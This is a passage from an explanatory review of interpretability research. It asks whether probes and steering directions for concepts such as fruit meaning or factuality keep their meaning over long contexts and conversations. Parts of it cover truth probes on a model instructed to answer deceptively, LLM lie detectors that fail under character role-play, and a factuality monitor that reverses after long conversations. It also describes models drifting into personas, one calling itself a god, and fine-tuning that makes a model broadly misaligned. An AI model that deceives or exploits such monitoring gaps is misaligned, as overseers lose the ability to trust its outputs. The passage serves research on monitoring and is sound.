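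They then corrupted the prompts by changing the descriptions in the examples, the words in the examples or the description in the question, and copied only the subspace part of the vector from the original run into the corrupted run. At the best layers, this recovered 91, 88 and 98 per cent, respectively, of the log-probability the correct word had lost, far more than copying a random subspace of the same size. Removing the subspace reduced the correct word's probability by more than 60 per cent at the layers where this had the most effect, but didn't eliminate it, so the model had other ways to reach the answer.

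The random subspaces are a weak control. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, only 14 per cent of a vector's squared length, whereas the chosen subspace was built from the directions in which the vectors differ. Copying the chosen subspace therefore transfers much more of the difference between the two runs.

A better test of structure used two sets of examples. Xu and colleagues took the difference between two concepts' vectors under the first set, rotated it to fit the subspace for the second set, and added it there. This shifted the model's preference from one word to the other almost as strongly as a difference measured under the second set. The relations between concepts therefore carried over from one prompt to another, and the model used them.

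*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 relations, such as that between a country and its capital. Llama 3 8B answered 66 per cent of questions correctly after 12 consistent examples, but 40 per cent without them. At layer 30 of 32, the researchers copied a 73-dimensional part of the last token's vector from a run with consistent examples into a run without them. This raised accuracy to 60.5 per cent, closing 79 per cent of the gap. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

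They also transferred the 73-dimensional part between prompts that asked about different relations of the same subject. The model gave the answer for the transferred relation 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace and 3.3 per cent for a subspace taken from an unrelated task.

The subspace is effective partly because Tang and colleagues chose the directions most closely associated with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers, which are the directions that raise those answers' scores. Two layers from the end of the model, copying the subspace comes close to copying the answer itself. In middle layers, replacing the whole vector began to change the relation before replacing such a subspace did, so the model may first represent the relation in other directions.

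### Why the results differ

These findings seem to contradict the failures on word grids, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Word grids | Reverse dictionary | Known relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Lepori, Linzen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
| What the text supplies | New relations between words | The task to perform | The relation to apply |
| Where the structure was measured | At the words | At the last token | At the last token |
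| Open models | 4 to 27 billion parameters | 3 to 70 billion | 7 and 8 billion |
| Intervention on vectors | None | Copying, removing and transferring a subspace | Copying and swapping a subspace |

The task is probably the most important difference. Llama had already learned in training that a raisin is a dried grape and that Paris is the capital of France, so the examples only had to indicate which kind of knowledge to use. On the grid, the model had to learn from the text which words were neighbours, then combine those relations in a way that never appeared in the walk. A model that can select a relation it learned in training may not be able to use one it has just picked up from context.

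Where the vector is measured also matters. The vector at the last token directly produces the answer, so the directions that distinguish answers are bound to have an effect there. The layout appears at the words of the walk, and the model has to bring it to other positions before it can influence an answer about a move.

Model size may explain some of the difference, but not most of it. Xu and colleagues found weaker effects in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B the random subspaces often worked as well as the chosen one. But Tang and colleagues found a strong effect in a model with 8 billion parameters, while Gemma 3 27B did poorly on the grid task. Testing the effect of size would require running the same grid task on models from one family, including one with at least 70 billion parameters.

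The form of the prompt clearly affects performance on the grid. Moving the walk into the user's message made the models worse at naming neighbours, and complete demonstrations made models better at the moves. Neither change had much effect on how clear the layout was. The number of examples of the rule is a less likely cause, because the grid prompts contained six or ten, and Llama 3.1 70B did well on the reverse dictionary after only one.

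### What a probe reads and what the model uses

The gap between readable and usable information also appears in tasks that don't involve learning a meaning from context. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. From step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the property that determined the right answer, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 12-billion-parameter model's own answers scored only 0.52 on the same scale early in training and 0.91 at the end.

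Xun also added each probe's direction to the model's vectors. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step, this had no more effect than adding random directions. In four of the five exceptions, all from the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answers the wrong way.

These results probably overstate the gap. If a probe can read a property after less than 1 per cent of training, that property may be close to the surface of the text, as it can be in narrow tasks with a fixed answer format. In the two largest models, the test's noise was larger than the biggest effect found anywhere in the study, so the test could have missed small effects. Adding more of a direction at one place is also a poor test of whether the model uses what was already there.

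In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed information instead. They used a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. When they removed the probe's whole direction at layer 20, the model's answer changed from "True" to "False", or the reverse, for 18 per cent of statements. So the model did use something that the probe detected in this case.

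The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed about 12 per cent of the answers. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed only 6 per cent, and removing random features changed about 1 per cent. Yet the probe-aligned features made up a larger part of the vector, and removing them moved the probe's reading about three times as far as removing the shared features did.

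When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how active each one was, as well as by its alignment with the probe, removing 16 features changed 17.6 per cent of the answers, almost as many as removing the entire direction. A probe can therefore help locate what the model uses if researchers don't rely on the probe's weights alone.

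## Do directions such as "factual" keep their meaning over a conversation?

A fruit probe multiplies a word vector by a fixed list of weights and adds up the results. If its reading for "strawberry" falls from 3 to 0 after a redefinition, the vector must have changed, because the weights are fixed. But to conclude that the word has lost its fruit meaning, we also have to assume that the direction set by these weights still stands for "is a fruit" at that point in the text. Researchers usually check this on short examples and assume it elsewhere. If a model uses the direction differently late in a long text, the probe will still measure the vector accurately along that direction, but it will be wrong to interpret the result as a measure of fruit meaning.

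More abstract directions have the same problem. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates factual answers from false ones. It separated them well at the start of a conversation, but by the end many false answers scored higher on it than true ones.

### A classifier for factual answers

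The researchers mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, and they filtered the results by hand. "Yes" was therefore correct as often as "No", so a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising one of the two words.

They gave Gemma every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the vector at the answer. A simple classifier then learned to tell factual answers from false ones, using general questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They summarised its performance on a set of questions with a margin score:

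margin = Σ [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the false one scores −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means the classifier tends to rank false answers above factual ones.

The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally. Such a shift occurred in one of the conversations, where both kinds of answer drifted towards the non-factual side. After a shift like this, a monitor that flags every answer below a fixed score could raise false alarms even if the margin stayed the same.

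### Opposite day

In the first test, Gemma was given a short script that said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The script then showed Gemma giving two false answers, one of them that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. The announcement alone weakened the direction's separation between factual and false answers, and after the examples, false answers scored higher than factual ones. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B too.

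It is more likely that the classifier had learned to detect which answer Gemma would give than that Gemma now represented the Earth as larger than the Sun. Suppose each answer has two properties, whether it is true and whether Gemma would give it at that point, each scored 1 for yes and −1 for no. The two nearly always agree in ordinary prompts, so training on those prompts doesn't determine how much weight the classifier puts on each. If it puts a weight of 1 on truth and 3 on the expected answer, a true answer scores 4 and a false one −4. On opposite day, the true answer scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the false one 2. The question's contribution to the margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false one's, goes from 8 to −4, although the truth component hasn't changed.

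Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the classifier's training data and refitted it. Gemma's expected answer no longer predicts the truth in this larger set, so training should push the classifier's weight on that answer towards zero. They used the refitted classifier for the longer conversations.

### What the conversations changed

The researchers replayed two written conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published work, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were factual.

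| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The refitted classifier followed much the same pattern in both conversations. Its margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. For example, it first ranked "No" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but by the end it ranked "Yes" higher. Some people would dispute which answer is true, and this is one reason to include the chakras conversation, where the right answers are less ambiguous.

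Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker effect, and the 4B model hardly changed. In the 27B model, the pattern was similar in most layers from about layer 24 onward, where the classifier first became reliable.

Each test question is new text at the end of the conversation, and the vector at its "Yes" or "No" can draw on everything before it, so a negative margin doesn't mean that the conversation rewrote any earlier vectors. The readings don't show whether the direction helped produce an answer, because the researchers took them after the answer was in the text.

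### A change of view, a role or a wrong label?

The reversal has at least three possible interpretations. The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true. The model may be playing a character who holds different views, while the ordinary facts remain available. Or the classifier may always have tracked something that correlated with factuality in the training data, rather than factuality itself.

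The readings reversed too quickly to fit well with a lasting change of view. When Gemma processed a script in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the factuality readings for consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side it was playing. In another test, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved a long way back towards the factual side, though not above zero.

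Stories about a topic also had less effect than conversations in which Gemma had apparently discussed it. After Gemma had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its readings for related questions barely changed. A story about a conscious model named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but much less than the conversations. This supports the role-playing interpretation, since a novelist doesn't have to adopt a character's opinions. But the stories and conversations also differed in content and number of turns, so the fictional framing may not explain the whole difference.

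Lampinen and colleagues also point out that conversations had a similar effect whether Gemma produced them itself or only replayed them. This is weaker evidence, because a decoder computes the same vectors for a given text no matter who wrote it. The comparison does show that the effect isn't limited to text that Gemma was unlikely to produce.

Other work has linked long conversations to changes in a model's character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an "Assistant Axis" that Lu and colleagues found in models' vectors. Models drift along this axis in long conversations, particularly when they reflect on themselves or talk with vulnerable users. Such drift seems likely in the consciousness conversation. It could also explain why Gemma's accuracy about its own identity fell from 90 to 63 per cent after the chakras conversation.

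Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked more directly at whether role-play changes a model's representation of truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play people from the past, such as Darwin, and used a truth probe to compare false statements that were widely accepted at the time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements the person would have rejected. A prompt was enough for Llama to adopt the character fully, but it only slightly raised the probe's scores for the accepted falsehoods relative to the others, and the two groups' scores stayed close.

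Their fine-tuned models show what a deeper change might look like. On a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one, training on in-character answers raised the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05 in Llama. When the researchers presented one of these statements as the model's own answer and then challenged it, the model defended it 14 per cent of the time. Training on a narrow set of harmful answers, which can make a model broadly misaligned, raised falsehoods that denied or excused atrocities by 0.28, and that model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time. These results come from changing the weights, so they don't show what a conversation can do. The challenge test would be worth repeating after a conversation.

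### Did the classifier track factuality?

Probes can respond to context for good reasons. If a text says that four children are playing in water, the sentence "The children are wet" should become more likely to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that truth probes in Llama 2 and OLMo generally responded to such premises. But the probes also often responded when the premise was replaced with an unrelated sentence or random characters. Even in these early models, the probes measured more than whether a sentence was true.

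Newer work has identified some properties that probes confuse with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models the roles of 15 characters with false views, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected each model's false answers in character and its true answers as an ordinary assistant. Then they placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart by recognising the prompt.

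They measured success by the probability that a probe scores a random true answer above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and below that the false answer scores higher more often than not. One earlier method, which asks the model whether it has just lied, scored 0.90 in Llama 3.3 70B when the true and false answers came after different prompts, but only 0.33 when both came after the same character prompt. The score of another probe, trained on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

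Many of the probes tracked whether an answer followed instructions, which was part of the problem. In one test, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appeared in the wrong kind of brackets and the false answer, 11, in the right kind. In Llama, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the false answers above the true ones more than half the time, and the remaining one gave inverted readings in some other tests.

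Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts, including questions that came with an instruction to always give the wrong answer. This probe scored 0.976 in Llama after a shared character prompt and at least 0.90 in all three models. One of the three was Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues also studied. Gemma can therefore play a character with false views while its vectors still separate true answers from false ones.

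This is good evidence that role-play doesn't erase the facts, but it doesn't explain why the opposite-day classifier, which had similar training, still failed after the conversations. That classifier may track what the current speaker sincerely believes. The speaker still knows the facts on opposite day, so the refitting couldn't separate the facts from the speaker's beliefs, but the two differ in the chakras conversation. However, von Klinski and colleagues' probe succeeded even though its training didn't explicitly separate them either.

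Other differences could also explain the results. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions about well-established facts and read the vector at the end of a full sentence, not at "Yes" or "No". They leave long conversations to future work. The obvious next step is to run their probe after the chakras conversation. If it still ranked the factual answers higher, the problem would be in the earlier classifier. For now, the most plausible explanation is that the model changed roles and the classifier is sensitive to roles.

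### Steering with a fixed direction

Researchers also steer models by adding a direction to their vectors, which pushes the output one way. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer, where it could still affect what Gemma said. With no conversation in the prompt, adding the direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made "Yes" less likely on chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its usual effect.

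The factuality margin had reversed in both conversations, so a reversed probe reading doesn't reliably predict a reversed steering effect. This may be because the two directions came from different positions.

Steering can also weaken without reversing. *DIAL* (2026) tests a method that steers the vector at every token in conversations of ten requests. From the second request on, the steered answers scored 0.65 lower on average than answers to the same requests asked alone. A version trained with earlier turns in the prompt scored at least 1.33 throughout, while the original method scored 0.75 by the tenth turn.

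A direction can have varied effects even if its meaning stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the next-token scores changed. Of the 10,632 features that were associated with facts about cities and countries and were active often enough to analyse, only 25 pushed the scores in a consistent direction.

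Features that support copying or rule-following were also inconsistent, with only 3 of 239 having a single direction of effect. A feature that helps copy a word should favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another, even though its function is the same in both. An inconsistent effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a feature has changed its meaning.

### What sparse autoencoders assume

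Sparse autoencoders use one dictionary of features for every position in a text. Researchers typically name a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active, then use that name wherever the feature appears. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this practice may fail if the model's use of a direction changes with context.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, identify a related assumption in how these autoencoders learn. Training minimises the average, over all tokens t, of

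‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t)

where x_t is the model's vector, D the dictionary, z_t the activity of each feature, and R a penalty for using many features. Each token contributes separately. Mathematically, this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token and come from the same distribution throughout.

In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues measured, the vectors varied along more dimensions later in a text, and the previous 500 tokens' vectors could account for up to 80 per cent of a vector's variance. A limit on the number of active features may therefore become too tight as a text goes on. If "strawberry" appears late in a long story, other features could fill the limit and exclude its fruit feature, even if the fruit component is as large as before.

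As an alternative, they propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each vector into two parts:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

An attention step over earlier tokens produces the predictable part, z_p,t. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then represents what is left, the novel part z_n,t. On web text, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's vectors, as much as the best standard autoencoder.

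The predictable part captured several kinds of structure that standard autoencoders mostly missed. In 50 stories with clear events, it was more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. It also recovered the layout in a version of Park and colleagues' graph-tracing task. When the researchers replaced the last word's predictable part with another word's, the predictions changed as expected for four of nine words, but the same edit with the other methods' features never worked.

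Some of this smoothness is built in, because the predictable part blends information from earlier tokens and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar blends. The results for garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat" are also hard to interpret. In the predictable part, the similarities between phrases were nearly the same for that sentence as for "The sailors man the boat", which has no misleading reading. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct structure, but a measure insensitive to the difference between "old" and "sailors" would give the same result. The edits to the word graph are better evidence, though they worked for fewer than half the words.

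Temporal Feature Analysis lets features depend on earlier text but uses the same dictionary D at every position. This relaxes the assumption that tokens are independent, but it doesn't test whether a feature's meaning stays constant. If a "factual" feature came to track a character's views, the method could mislabel it just as an ordinary autoencoder would. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains autoencoders on the average vector of a whole span, because features for concepts often appear at scattered positions. This may describe a conversational turn better, but averaging can't show what a feature means at a particular word.

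### When a measure works for only some tasks

The same caution applies to measures of the overall shape of a model's vectors. Hosseini and colleagues treated the vectors for successive tokens as points on a path through the vector space. They measured how sharply the path turns at each step, as the angle between one movement and the next:

c_k = arccos(v_k · v_{k+1} / (‖v_k‖ ‖v_{k+1}‖)), where v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k

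A straighter path, meaning one that turns less, might make the next vector easier to predict. In Gemma 2 27B's middle layers, paths were straighter for natural text than for shuffled text. On word grids, they also became straighter with more context, as the model got better at predicting neighbours. Across five context lengths, average straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only five points and both quantities rise with length.

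The link disappeared when the model learned from examples such as "Latvia" and "Riga". The path through the repeated formatting became straighter with more examples, but the path through the answers didn't. With riddles, the answer paths became less straight. Results from word grids alone might have suggested that straightness is a general sign of learning from context. Hosseini and colleagues suggest from these correlations that models use different mechanisms for different tasks.

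### Trusting a probe late in a text

Before relying on a probe late in a long text, a researcher should test it there on items with known answers. These items have to be close to the topic in doubt. After the chakras conversation, the classifier still worked on basic science questions, so a check limited to those would have missed its failure on chakras. The true and false versions of each item should also follow exactly the same text.

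The training data also needs cases that separate the property of interest from others that usually accompany it. For truth, those others include what the model is likely to say, what the instructions ask for and what the current character thinks. The training examples, or at least the tests, should include long texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and that good results across different kinds of input required both varied training data and a better probe design.

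A probe's accuracy can also depend on the layer and the format of the text. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain statements and then applied it to chats. In Llama, the probe did no better than chance on chats at layers 24 to 30 but worked well at layer 56. If they had used only the earlier layers, they could have mistaken a failure of the probe for a change in the model.

When a text uses "strawberry" as the name of a phone company, a good check needs more than a comparison with a neutral text. It would also place fruits that the text hasn't redefined, such as "raspberry", near the later "strawberry". If the probe still classifies "raspberry" as a fruit but not "strawberry", the model's representation of "strawberry" in particular has probably changed. If it classifies neither as a fruit, the direction may no longer mean "is a fruit" in that text, so the probe can't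 show whether "strawberry" has lost its pretrained meaning.
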